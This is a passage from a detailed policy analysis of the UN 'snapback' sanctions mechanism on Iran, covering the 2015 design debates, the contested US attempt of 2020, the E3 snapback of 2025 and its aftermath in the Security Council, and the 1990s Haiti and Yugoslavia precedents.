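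Paragraph 14 of the resolution gave businesses only narrow protection. Returning sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts already signed, provided that the contracts and their execution were consistent with both the deal and the earlier sanctions resolutions. Read literally, this meant a company could not go on delivering goods that those resolutions banned just because it had signed the contract in time. Brookings' *Countering misconceptions about sanctions snapback* similarly argued, in defence of the deal, that nobody would be punished for business that was legal at the time, but that business done after a snapback could bring sanctions. Paragraph 29 also asked states to block Iranian claims over contracts that the UN sanctions had prevented anyone from performing.

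The power to trigger snapback expired on 18 October 2025, which gave states a reason to use it before then. After that date, Russia or China could again veto new UN sanctions over the nuclear programme. A state that would have preferred to keep talking might therefore send a notification in September to avoid losing the option.

If the sanctions returned before that date, the expiry date no longer applied. The restored sanctions had no end date, so a successful snapback recreated the reverse veto that had kept sanctions on Iraq for more than a decade.

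### One large penalty for small breaches

Critics in 2015 objected that the penalty was too large to use. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, wrote that the deal had one punishment for every breach, large or small. In another analysis, it predicted that Iran would cheat in small steps, because when the only sentence is capital punishment, "only capital crimes will be prosecuted".

Adam Szubin, the US Treasury official in charge of sanctions, told the Senate Banking Committee that snapback did not have to be all or nothing. Sanction Law's *Szubin on Snapback Sanctions* treats this as confirmation that Washington could respond to small breaches in several ways. The US government could restore its own sanctions one by one, as testimony published by FDD (2015), a think tank critical of the deal, acknowledged. But under paragraph 12 of resolution 2231, all the provisions of the six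 UN resolutions return together. The Security Council would have to adopt a separate resolution to restore only some of them.

Senator Chuck Schumer, a Democrat who opposed the deal, said in a statement carried by The Washington Times (2015) that the United States could restore all the UN sanctions alone but would need other countries' cooperation to restore only some of them. He feared that if Washington insisted on the full set, European countries, Russia or China might consider the punishment too severe and not comply.

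The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gave the best answer to this, describing the full snapback as one of several possible responses to a breach, and among the strongest. In its view, the threat of a full return would make hesitant powers eager to negotiate a milder resolution with the United States. Suppose Iran had exceeded one limit and Washington wanted only the missile sanctions back. Russia would ordinarily veto them, but with a full return due in 30 days, it might accept them to avoid the return of all six resolutions.

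This depends on whether the others believe the threat. If Iran would leave the deal after all sanctions returned, the United States might prefer to tolerate a minor breach, and Russia could reject the milder resolution and wait for Washington to withdraw its notification. The threat is more believable after a serious breach, because the United States then has less of a deal left to lose. The critics therefore seem to have been right about small breaches, but their objection is weaker for large ones, which mattered most.

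### Whether the snapback kept investors away

A foreign company considering a ten-year project in Iran had reason to worry about a rule that could restore sanctions in 65 days. The drafters evidently expected this worry, since they included paragraphs to reassure businesses. But no study seems to separate fear of the UN snapback from companies' other reasons to stay away.

American sanctions were probably the more important reason. The United States kept those it had imposed over terrorism and human rights, as Power told the council in July 2015, and a new president could restore the rest without asking the UN. The UN sanctions mainly restricted nuclear, missile and military trade, so their return would have affected a carmaker less directly than losing access to American banks.

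The French energy company Total signed a contract in 2017 to develop part of Iran's South Pars gas field, despite the snapback. It gave up the project in 2018 after the United States left the deal and did not exempt the company from its renewed sanctions, although the UN sanctions had not returned. This shows that an investor could accept the risk of a UN snapback and still leave when one government restored its own sanctions, but not how many other companies the snapback had discouraged from signing contracts.

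## The failed American attempt to restore sanctions on Iran in 2020

The United States was the first to try the snapback, two years after leaving the deal. On 8 May 2018 President Trump signed a memorandum titled "Ceasing U.S. Participation in the JCPOA", which also ordered the return of American sanctions. John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, told reporters that day that Washington was not using resolution 2231 "because we're out of the deal". Larry Johnson, a former UN assistant secretary-general for legal affairs, quotes the remark to counter the later American claim in *Pompeo’s Attempt to “Snapback” UN Security Council Sanctions on Iran* (2020).

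Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019, and in January 2020 the E3 took a complaint to the Joint Commission. They were widely reported to be trying to save the deal, and the commission's deadline became open-ended at their initiative, according to Sievers and Daws.

### A lost vote and a letter

The UN restrictions on Iran's trade in conventional arms were due to end on 18 October 2020. The United States asked the Security Council to keep them "until the Security Council decides otherwise", which would have given every permanent member a reverse veto over the embargo. On 14 August, the United States and the Dominican Republic voted for the draft, China and Russia voted against it, and the other eleven members abstained (Djani (2020), in *Letter dated 15 August 2020 from the President of the Security Council*). Because the draft fell short of the nine votes it needed, the Chinese and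 Russian votes did not count as vetoes. Some of the abstaining members shared the American concern, including Estonia, which condemned attacks with Iranian weapons but did not want the nuclear deal to collapse.

Six days later Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, notified the council that Iran was in "significant non-performance" of the deal. His letter, attached to Craft (2020), *Letter dated 20 August 2020*, listed uranium enriched above the limit of 3.67 percent and a stockpile above 300 kilograms, among other breaches. The E3 also complained of "systematic Iranian non-compliance" that day, in a statement that the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) reproduces, but they said that the United States could not send the notification because it had left the deal.

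Within two days, thirteen of the fifteen members had told the president much the same. Kridelka (2020) reviews their letters in *Tenth six-month report of the Facilitator*. They came from the E3, Russia and China, as well as Belgium, Estonia, Indonesia, Niger, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, South Africa, Tunisia and Viet Nam. China asked the president not to circulate the American letter as a notification. Only the Dominican Republic took no position.

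On 25 August Russia asked the president, Dian Triansyah Djani, how he would proceed. He answered that he could take no further action because the members did not agree, according to Security Council Report's *September 2020 Monthly Forecast* (2020). Niger took over the presidency in September and kept to that decision. Its ambassador, Abdou Abarry, added that any other member could submit a draft to continue the sanctions relief, including "the United States themselves" (quoted by Nichols (2020), in *New UN council president stands by dismissal of US sanctions move*), but no member did.

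The thirty days ended at midnight Greenwich Mean Time on 19 September. Pompeo announced that "virtually all UN sanctions" had returned, and the United States threatened to penalise countries that failed to enforce them (Arms Control Association, *UN Defies United States on Sanctions Snapback*). The E3 had written a day earlier that the old sanctions would remain terminated.

The United States maintained its claim for five months. On 18 February 2021, the Biden administration withdrew the letters making the claim and stated that the six old resolutions remained terminated (United States, *Letter dated 18 February 2021*, 2021). Iran welcomed this but replied that the United States was still not a participant and had gained no rights by withdrawing the letters (Takht Ravanchi, *Letter dated 24 February 2021*, 2021).

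### Who counted as a participant

In paragraph 10 of *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, the UN Security Council "encourages" seven named states, including the United States, and the EU to settle disputes through the deal's procedures. The text labels them "JCPOA participants" in brackets after their names. Paragraph 11 lets "a JCPOA participant State" notify the council, without defining the phrase again.

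Craft (2020), *Letter dated 21 August 2020*, made the American legal case that paragraph 10 defines the participants as a fixed list. It argues that the drafters added the word "State" in paragraph 11 to leave out the EU, so they had evidently considered whom to exclude and had excluded nobody else. They also could have written "currently" participating but did not. The letter adds that only the Security Council can amend its resolutions, so a president's memorandum could not take the United States off the list. For comparison, it cites a resolution that defines "the Malian parties" as Mali's government and two coalitions of armed groups, a list that no single state can shorten. It also argues that the JCPOA was a non-binding political arrangement, so leaving it broke no law and did not change the resolution. FDD's *FAQ* (2020) had already concluded in July that the United States was a participant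 "in perpetuity".

The other side relied on the ordinary meaning of "participant". Völkerrechtsblog's *Note on the United States’ Claim to Activate the Snapback Mechanism* (2020), signed by more than twenty lawyers, most of them professors of international law, argued that the United States had become a participant by joining the deal, and that the resolution merely attached certain rights to that status. It would be absurd, the Note argued, for the council to have kept those rights for a state that chose to leave. Johnson adds that paragraph 10, whose verb is "encourages", decides nothing and only describes who the participants were in July 2015.

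The text is less clear than Belgium's mission to the UN and the lawyers suggested when they called the case "crystal clear". A list followed by a label in brackets is a common way to define a term, and a binding paragraph can use a term that a non-binding one defines, so Johnson's point about the verb does not refute the American argument. But the paragraph containing the list also directs the listed states to the deal's dispute procedures, which a state outside the deal cannot use. On the American reading, the council had left the last step of the process open to a state that could no longer take the earlier ones. The comparison with Mali is also imperfect, because participation is something a state does and can stop doing.

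Some of the objections went further than they needed to. The lawyers cited the International Court of Justice's 1971 opinion on Namibia, which held that a party that disowns or does not fulfil its obligations cannot keep the rights it claims from the relationship. Russia had already made the same argument. FDD had answered in July that the court was writing about South Africa's mandate over Namibia, and that the United States had never broken the binding parts of resolution 2231. Craft pointed out in her letter that Iran had broken the resolution's arms restrictions and still enjoyed its benefits.

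That reply has some force. If a breach were enough to end a state's rights, Iran would have lost its own. Paragraph 36 of the JCPOA also lets a dissatisfied participant stop carrying out its commitments, without providing that it then stops being a participant. The case against the United States therefore has to rest on the claim that it left the agreement. The 2018 memorandum supports that claim, since it directed officials to "cease the participation of the United States", but the letter of August 2020 describes the same act as a decision to cease performing commitments.

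The objectors seem to have had the better reading, mainly because Washington had repeatedly and plainly said that it had left the deal. Bolton himself wrote that August that it was "too cute by half" to be in the deal for some purposes and out for others. But the drafters had left the Americans a respectable argument.

### How the attempt failed without an override vote

The thirteen could not have won a vote, because the United States would have vetoed any draft to continue the relief, as Pompeo had promised. Waiting would not have helped either, at least on paper, because the sanctions were also due to return if no vote took place. They could only argue that no notification had arrived and that the thirty days had therefore never begun. Submitting a draft would have weakened that argument by suggesting that there was something to vote on.

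From 30 August, the council's president, first Indonesia and then Niger, had to submit a draft only if the American letter counted. Resolution 2231 does not give the president the power to decide whether it did. Djani did not claim that power and relied on the lack of consensus.

The lack of consensus, taken literally, was a poor reason for the president not to act. The negotiators had designed the snapback to work without consensus, and if disagreement excused the president from acting, Russia could block any notification by objecting to it. Indonesia had given a better reason on 21 August, when it wrote as an ordinary member that the American letter was not a notification within the meaning of paragraph 11.

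A council president who sided with Washington could have submitted the draft for the United States to veto. The United States could also have submitted one itself, as FDD had expected it to do if the president refused. Johnson describes how the other members might have responded by blocking the agenda, which the council must adopt before it can discuss anything. Adoption takes nine votes and cannot be vetoed, so seven abstentions would have ended the meeting. A briefing on human rights in Syria failed this way in 2018, with eight votes in favour. FDD thought the United States could defeat such tactics with a "double veto", by first vetoing the claim that the question was procedural and then vetoing the motion itself.

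Nobody tried any of this, and it would have done little to settle the dispute, which was about whether the American letter counted as a valid notification. No one had the job of deciding that. If the letter was valid, blocking the meeting would have left the council without a resolution to continue the relief, and the sanctions would have returned, but if it was invalid, an American veto would not have restored them.

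Each government decided for itself whether the sanctions were back in force. UN sanctions depend on work by people who did not trigger them. Council members would have had to revive the 1737 Committee, and the UN Secretariat would have had to support it and find experts to monitor the sanctions. Governments worldwide would have had to stop shipments and freeze assets. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Allies Spar Over Iran Sanctions*, Guterres wrote that it was not his place to act as though the question were settled. He would do nothing until the council clarified the matter, which was unlikely because the United States had a veto.

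In practice this left the sanctions relief in place. The resolution sets a default for what follows a notification, but none for a dispute about whether anyone has sent a valid one. The sanctions therefore returned automatically only for those who accepted the American notification as valid, and most officials and governments carried on as before.

The United States could still punish companies under its own laws, and it announced new sanctions in September. *United States Fails to Secure Multilateral Snapback Sanctions Against Iran* (2021) explains that European firms faced these penalties while an EU statute forbade them to comply with the sanctions. But the United States had been imposing its own sanctions since 2018. The snapback was supposed to add enforcement by other countries, and almost none joined in.

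The objectors' position was stronger because they were nearly unanimous and included America's closest allies. If the council had been evenly split, some states might have enforced the sanctions while others traded freely, and the better legal argument might not have prevailed. Russia and China used the same tactic in 2025 when they rejected the notification from the E3, whose right to notify was much stronger than America's.

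### What the drafters left out

A few more words in paragraph 11 would have prevented the argument over who could send a notification. The drafters could have given the right to "a State participating in the JCPOA on the date of the notification", or to the seven named states "whether or not they remain in the JCPOA". Either would have worked, though the second is hard to defend. In an AI treaty, the second wording would let a state leave to train models above the compute cap and then send a notice that lowered the cap for the members who stayed.

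The text also has to specify when a state loses the right to trigger snapback. The JCPOA had no withdrawal clause, so the best evidence that the United States had left was a memorandum from the president to his own officials. A written notice of withdrawal with an effective date would be much harder to reinterpret two years later. A state should not lose the right merely for breaking its commitments, because the accused state would then answer every notification with a complaint about the sender's conduct, and would usually find grounds for one.

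A fixed date creates its own problem, because a state could trigger the snapback just before it leaves. Washington could have tried this in 2018, when nobody could have questioned its standing, but it would first have had to go through the dispute stages while still in the deal. A treaty might therefore suspend the right as soon as a member gives notice of withdrawal. It should also set rules for a member that returns. Johnson thought the United States could become a participant again by revoking the memorandum and lifting its sanctions, but the deal did not say whether the others had to agree.

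The hardest choice is who decides whether the sender of a notification has standing when members disagree. Johnson argues that only the remaining participants can say who their fellow participants are, and on 1 September 2020 the Joint Commission said that the United States was no longer a participant. But Iran sat on that commission, and if such a body had to approve every notification by consensus, the accused state could block them all. A vote of the full council without vetoes would avoid this, though members who opposed the sanctions would be tempted to vote against the sender's standing for that reason alone.

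It might be safer to have the official who keeps the list of members check, within a few days, only whether the sender was on it when the notice arrived. The treaty would also need a default in case the official was late or refused to answer. If the notice then counts as valid, an official who favors the accused state cannot protect it by stalling, but a state that has left the treaty can trigger the snapback. If the notice counts as invalid, the official can stop the snapback by stalling.

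## The European snapback of 2025 and the dispute over whether it took effect

The E3 helped defeat the American snapback in 2020, then used the procedure themselves in 2025. They had stayed in the deal, so the objection that had stopped Pompeo did not apply to them.

By then little of the deal was working. Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent purity. The deal's limit was 3.67 percent, and weapons-grade uranium is about 90 percent. In June 2025 the IAEA's board of governors found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations, which let inspectors check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Israel then attacked Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined the attacks. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

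### Why the E3 acted in August

The E3 could have waited until mid-September and still met the 18 October deadline, but the thirty days after a September notification would have run into October, when Russia was to take over the council's presidency. The E3 therefore warned that they would act by the end of August unless Iran returned to serious negotiations, as Security Council Report explains. Under the rules, a hostile president could not have stopped the sanctions, but two presidents in 2020 had declined to treat the American letter as a notification, and a Russian president would presumably have done the same with a European one.

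The three foreign ministers notified the council by letter on 28 August. They cited a stockpile of more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the deal's limit of about 203 kilograms (300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride). Nobody outside Iran could say where the several hundred kilograms enriched to 60 percent were. The ministers also complained of Iran's thousands of advanced centrifuges and its restrictions on monitoring.

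The E3 had earlier offered Iran a temporary extension of resolution 2231 in return for restoring the inspectors' access, accounting for its highly enriched uranium and resuming talks with the United States on a new deal. According to the E3, Iran did not engage with the offer.

Iran had little reason to like the proposed extension. It would have kept the threat of a snapback alive and required concessions from Iran, including talks with the United States, which had bombed it a few weeks earlier. Without an extension, the threat would end on 18 October unless the E3 sent a notification first, and the E3 would permanently lose the power to trigger a snapback.

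Iran made a small concession after the thirty days began. On 9 September its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, and Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, signed an agreement in Cairo on resuming inspections. Iran would reportedly provide an account of its highly enriched uranium, and the two sides would then negotiate how inspections should work. But the agreement set Iran no deadlines, and nobody could have checked its results before the thirty days ended. A call between Araghchi and the European ministers on 17 September brought no breakthrough.

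### Two votes with the same result

South Korea, which held the council presidency in September, introduced the required draft on 8 September and delayed the vote while the talks continued. The draft's single operative paragraph provided that the old sanctions would "remain terminated". On 19 September, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*.

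The draft to continue sanctions relief fell five votes short of the nine it needed, so the votes against it by France, the United Kingdom and the United States did not count as vetoes. Voting on whether to continue relief, rather than whether to reimpose sanctions, still affected the outcome. If the nine opponents had instead voted for a new sanctions resolution, they would have had exactly enough votes to pass it, but Russia or China would have vetoed it.

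South Korea, which had submitted the draft as president, abstained from the vote. Its representative said the abstention was meant to encourage more diplomacy, but in practice it helped the E3 as much as a vote against the draft would have.

The British ambassador, Barbara Woodward, warned that adopting the draft would have ended the six old resolutions permanently. Because the snapback was due to expire in a month, a vote to continue the relief was in effect a vote to make it permanent. Members could not vote on 19 September to allow a few more months for talks.

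Russia and China offered that option a week later. Their draft would have moved the expiry date to 18 April 2026, allowed for a further extension, and urged the deal's original participants to resume negotiations. On 26 September every member voted as it had before, with four in favour, nine against and two abstaining.

The main objection to the extension was that it required too little of Iran. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* records that Slovenia wanted precisely defined conditions and that Sierra Leone found the text lacking in concrete steps with deadlines. Russia's representative answered that the text contained virtually everything the Western members had called for. The text encouraged cooperation between Iran and the inspectors, but the E3 wanted Iran to act first.

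By rejecting an extension, the E3 presumably also turned down more time in which they could trigger the snapback. But accepting it would have meant stopping a process that was about a day from completion, and any further extension would have needed Russia's consent.

The sanctions were due to return at 8 p.m. in New York on Saturday 27 September, as The Star's *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails* (2025) reports. That was midnight GMT, so some accounts date the return to 27 September and others to 28 September.

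### Whether the notification was valid

After the second vote, Russia's representative told the council, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." Russia, China and Iran have held that position since.

One of their arguments is that the E3 skipped the deal's dispute stages. CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, says a state can trigger the snapback only after the 35-day process has failed. Woodward replied that the snapback requires only that a participant state give notice of what it believes to be significant non-performance. The E3 had complained to the Joint Commission in January 2020 but later suspended the process.

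The wording of resolution 2231 favours Woodward. But the JCPOA expects good-faith efforts to settle the dispute first, and a complaint that the E3 had themselves suspended is weak evidence of such efforts. A new complaint filed by 24 July 2025 could have completed the 35-day dispute process before 28 August. It would probably not have changed any votes, but it would have removed the objectors' best legal argument.

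They also argue that the E3 had lost their rights by breaking the deal. Araghchi wrote to the council on 20 July 2025 that the E3 had lost their status as participants through "flagrant violations". In Iran's view, the Europeans had failed to deliver the promised economic benefits after the United States left, and had kept some of their own sanctions in place. Mishra reports in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* that Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, made a similar charge on 19 September. The E3 said they had kept the sanctions because Iran was not complying, and France denies that it ever violated its obligations.

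This argument has the same flaw as the one made in 2020, because Iran had exceeded the deal's limits since 2019 but still claimed the benefit of the expiry date.

China adds that the crisis began with the American withdrawal and "maximum pressure", and that these left Iran no choice but to scale back its compliance. This is a serious point about whether it was fair for the E3 to use their power, but it does not affect whether they had that power.

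The last argument is about the expiry date. Under Resolution 2231, unless there was a snapback, the council would stop considering Iran's nuclear programme on 18 October 2025 and drop the item "Non-Proliferation" from its agenda. Russia, China and Iran say that this happened. A year later, Iran's representative told the council that it had permanently stopped considering the matter on that date, according to El Balad, an Egyptian news site. The E3 and most other members say that only the paragraphs about suspending the sanctions expired.

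Whether the sanctions returned depends on whether the notification was valid, not on the expiry date of 18 October. If it was valid, the sanctions had already been back for three weeks by then, and if it was invalid, they had never returned. But the expiry lets the objectors hold their position indefinitely, because in their view there is no longer a deal whose terms anyone could enforce.

The E3 seem to have the better case overall, though it is weaker on procedure than Woodward's answer suggests. As in 2020, no court or official had the job of deciding whether the snapback had taken effect. But in 2020 thirteen council members rejected the American letter and Guterres waited for instructions, while in 2025 most members accepted the European letter, as did the UN Secretariat, whose staff would have to support the sanctions. Russia has since called the Secretariat leadership's position "erroneous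 and unlawful", as the United Nations recorded in June 2026.

### A committee that could not act

If the six resolutions were back, the 1737 Committee was too. It consists of all the council's members and decides by consensus, so Russia and China could block almost any action.

The Security Council has to agree each year on who will chair its committees, and the dispute over Iran held up the whole list for 2026, including chairs of committees that had nothing to do with Iran. Pakistan suggested dealing with the 1737 Committee separately, but by mid-September the members had still not agreed.

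The United States tried to get around this in March 2026, when it held the council's presidency. It took on the functions of the committee's chair, drafted the report that the committee must submit to the council every 90 days, and included a briefing in the month's programme of work. Russia and China objected to the report and blocked the programme, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

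The United States called the meeting anyway, on 12 March. Russia asked for a vote on the agenda and lost it eleven to two, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. The vote was procedural, so vetoes did not apply. Liberia's representative said the country had voted with the majority out of respect for the council's own decisions, not political alignment, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*.

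So the committee could not run the sanctions, although the council could discuss them. In April the Secretariat proposed eight people for the panel of experts, the independent investigators who report to the committee on violations. Russia and China rejected all eight, and apparently also opposed an American request to update the list of sanctioned people and companies.

Colombia held the presidency in June and followed the American example. Its draft report covered the nine months since the snapback, during which the committee had held no meetings. Russia and China objected to that report as well, so the council met on 9 June without a report.

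The draft did record one kind of business that had gone through, which was exemptions from the asset freeze. The committee had received 13 requests and objected to none, according to Security Council Report. Each time, Russia and China wrote that they did not recognise the committee, without objecting to the exemption itself. Exemptions apparently went through if no member objected, and objecting would have been awkward for governments that deny the committee exists. Russia and China could still block anything that needed the committee's approval.

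### The veto on the expert panel

Unlike the committee, the panel has a fixed term, according to The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*. The snapback revived the panel in September 2025, and its mandate needed renewing a year later.

Both sides restated their positions at a council meeting on 10 September 2026. Britain called for the prompt appointment of a chair and experts. Nebenzya replied that Russia would not allow anyone to reimpose sanctions on Iran "under any circumstances", as The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) reports. Kossaify's *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (2026) reports that the American envoy said the United States would look to partners to strengthen the sanctions.

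On 17 September the United States put a one-year extension of the panel's mandate to a vote. Eleven members voted for it, Russia and China voted against, and Somalia and Pakistan abstained. The count was the same as in March, but this time the question was substantive, so the two negative votes were vetoes.

The veto removed a panel that had never had any members, so little changed immediately. But Russia and China no longer have to keep rejecting candidates, because there will be no panel unless the council adopts a new resolution, which they can also veto.

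Jennifer Locetta, the American representative, said the experts would have exposed forbidden defence cooperation between Iran and its partners. Britain accused Russia of using Iranian-designed drones in Ukraine and compared the veto with the one that ended 14 years of UN monitoring of the North Korea sanctions in March 2024, according to The National. Nebenzya said the draft had no legal basis. Russia may well have wanted to avoid scrutiny, but even without that motive it could hardly have voted to monitor sanctions that it says do not exist.

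The table sets out what each step needed and how it ended.

| Step | What it needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Return of the six resolutions | No decision to continue the relief within 30 days | Back since 28 September 2025, according to most members |
| A council meeting on the sanctions | Nine votes, no veto possible | Went ahead in March 2026 by 11 votes to 2 |
| A chair for the committee | Agreement among council members | None by mid-September 2026 |
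| Eight experts and an updated sanctions list | Consensus in the committee | Russia and China refused |
| The committee's reports | Consensus in the committee | Russia and China refused in March and June 2026 |
| Another year for the panel | Nine votes and no veto | Russia and China vetoed it on 17 September 2026 |

In 2015 the drafters reversed the voting rule for reimposing sanctions but not for appointing the people who would monitor them. They could have made the panel last as long as the sanctions, and let the Secretary-General's candidates take up their posts unless nine members objected. Russia and China might not have accepted this at the time. A similar problem arose at the World Trade Organization when one country blocked appointments to the appeals body.

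Western governments have since considered monitoring the sanctions from outside the council. According to the Greek news site Enikos, France's ambassador mentioned the model adopted after the North Korea panel ended, when eleven states set up their own monitoring team. Massoud (2026) reports in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* that by 1 October the United States was pushing for a new multilateral body to monitor the Iran sanctions. A group of willing states would not need Russia's agreement, but Russia could dismiss its findings more easily than those of a UN panel.

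The council still meets on this subject. On 27 October it again adopted its agenda by eleven votes to two, with two abstentions (News, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access*, 2026).

### What governments did differently

The clearest change came within days, when the UN reissued its list of people and companies subject to the asset freeze on 28 September 2025 and the EU issued the regulations needed to apply the sanctions (Iran Watch, 2025). In 2020, by contrast, the EU's largest members had treated the old sanctions as terminated. The 13 exemption requests also suggest that some governments or banks take the freeze seriously, since they would not need exemptions if they were ignoring it.

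Russia and China say the sanctions do not bind them. The United States accuses Russia of repeatedly acquiring short-range ballistic missiles from Iran and of supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026, according to VOA, which was presenting the American government's view. If the helicopter claim is true, the snapback did not stop that delivery. The missile claim is harder to use as evidence, because missiles bought before the snapback would not have broken a UN resolution that was not then in force.

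China's conduct is less clear. In late 2025 Iran still seemed not to have replaced the mixers for solid missile fuel that Israel had destroyed a year earlier. Chinese firms sell such mixers, and Iran Watch found no indication from Beijing of whether it would supply them. The restored resolutions forbid such trade, but the panel that would have investigated it is missing.

The wider economic effect is almost impossible to isolate. The United States already had its own heavy sanctions on Iran and kept adding to them, which required no UN resolution. On the day of the veto, it targeted two companies accused of moving money for sanctioned Iranians through digital currencies, as The Times of Israel's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* reports. The war, which began on 28 February 2026 when American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, makes the effect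 even harder to isolate. Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, and the United States blockaded Iranian ports. Any fall in Iran's trade during 2026 would have had much larger causes than the UN sanctions.

### Inspectors, air strikes and the snapback

The E3 had wanted inspectors back in Iran's nuclear sites, but more than a year later inspectors were still absent from nearly all of them. The snapback was probably not the main reason. The inspectors left in June 2025 because of the air strikes, and Iran's parliament suspended cooperation soon afterwards, two months before the E3 wrote to the council.

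The snapback probably damaged the Cairo agreement, the one attempt to bring inspectors back. Araghchi said in October 2025 that the agreement no longer applied now that the sanctions had returned, and Iran declared it finished in November after the IAEA's board criticised Iran again. In this account, the threat of sanctions helped produce an agreement that their return then helped end. But the agreement had set no dates for visits to the bombed sites, so it is uncertain how much access was lost.

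The second war made matters worse. On 15 November 2026 Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war had definitively ended and Iran's conditions were met. He also suspected that the agency wanted to learn how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Both reasons he stated concern the attacks, though his unspecified conditions might include sanctions relief.

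The IAEA therefore still cannot say what happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which could be enough for up to ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power station in September 2026 (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*), but no other site. At a meeting of the agency's board on 19 November, the United States and the E3 accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

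Iran's restraint is also hard to credit to the snapback. The restored resolutions forbid it to enrich uranium, and Grossi told the council in October 2026 that remote monitoring had found no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the bombed facilities, as Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites* reports. But two rounds of bombing and the risk of a third are a more obvious explanation than a UN ban that Iran considers void. Iranian officials had also warned that a snapback could lead Iran to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It does not seem to have left, since Grossi still treats its inspection agreement under the treaty as binding and Tehran still claims to honour its obligations to the agency.

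In September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. According to NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access*, observers considered the step largely symbolic because Russia and China can veto any new sanctions. The E3 had avoided such a veto a year earlier by using snapback, which they could use only once.

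### Lifting the sanctions a second time

American diplomats said in September 2025 that the sanctions could still be removed through negotiation. But the snapback had recreated the reverse veto, so any one of France, the United Kingdom or the United States could keep the sanctions in place. Before the snapback, Iran only had to avoid a notification until 18 October.

A settlement would also need careful wording, because Russia and China say the sanctions they would be voting to lift do not exist. They could probably support a text like the South Korean draft, which said the sanctions would "remain terminated", but the Western members would be unlikely to accept a phrase implying that the sanctions had never come back. A resolution declaring only that the old measures are not in force from a given date might suit both sides.

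Nobody has had to draft it yet. The United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire in April 2026, and by early June they were reportedly close to a memorandum that would end the war and open talks on sanctions relief. In late October, Trump said he was still deciding whether to make a deal with Iran or "finish them off".

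## Suspended UN sanctions on Haiti and Yugoslavia in the 1990s

Two decades before the Iran deal, the Security Council suspended sanctions on Haiti and Yugoslavia and kept a quick way to restore them. In both cases, restoring them was to start with a report from an official, whereas the Iran deal relied on a complaint from a state. Sergey Lavrov, then Russia's UN ambassador, voted for the last of these arrangements in November 1995. Thirty years later, as foreign minister, he attributed the Iranian snapback to a private deal between Zarif and Kerry.

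### Seven weeks of relief for Haiti

Haiti's army overthrew President Jean-Bertrand Aristide in September 1991. In *Resolution 841*, adopted in June 1993, the UN Security Council decided to ban sales of oil and arms to the country and to freeze its rulers' funds. The measures would begin automatically on 23 June unless the Secretary-General reported that, given the state of the negotiations, they were not warranted.

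They did begin, and on 3 July Aristide and the army's commander, Raoul Cédras, signed the Governors Island Agreement, under which the president would return by 30 October. The two also agreed that the UN would suspend the sanctions as soon as a new prime minister took office. After the Secretary-General reported that this had happened, the council suspended the sanctions on 27 August in *Resolution 861 (1993)*.

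In paragraph 2 of that resolution, the council confirmed its "readiness" to end the suspension immediately if the Secretary-General, taking account of the views of his counterpart at the Organization of American States, reported that the parties or any other authorities in Haiti had not complied in good faith. The council would still have had to vote after such a report, and any permanent member could have vetoed the return of the sanctions, so this was not a snapback. Resolution 841, adopted two months earlier, had a stronger clause. If the Secretary-General had first called off the sanctions and later reported bad faith, they would have come into force at once.

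On 11 October armed men at the docks in Port-au-Prince kept an American ship from landing troops for a UN mission. Two days later the Secretary-General reported that the army had not complied. The same day, the council unanimously adopted resolution 873, which would end the suspension just before midnight on 18 October unless he reported that the parties were carrying out the agreement in full. He made no such report, so the sanctions returned after 52 days of relief.

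Reimposing the sanctions took one vote and five days. Because no member objected, the lack of an automatic trigger delayed the council by a few hours at most. If a permanent member had been protecting the army, it could have vetoed the reimposition, and paragraph 2 would have been useless.

The timing of the relief was probably a bigger weakness than the voting rule. The council suspended the sanctions when the prime minister took office, two months before the army had to let Aristide come home. In the meantime the army could import fuel, and the council had no way to take back whatever the army stored. The restored sanctions did not bring Aristide back, even after the council widened them in May 1994. He returned that October, only after American troops had landed.

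### Yugoslavia and the closed border

The Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, by then only Serbia and Montenegro, had been under a UN trade embargo since May 1992 over the war in Bosnia. In August 1994 its government closed the border with the Bosnian Serbs, who had rejected a peace plan that it supported. Only food, medical supplies and clothing could still cross.

The council rewarded Belgrade in *Resolution 943 (1994)* by suspending a few of the lighter sanctions. It allowed passenger flights to Belgrade, the ferry from Bar to the Italian port of Bari, and sporting and cultural exchanges to resume, but kept the trade embargo in place. Russia was among the seven sponsors of the *Draft resolution* (1994), along with the United States, Britain and France.

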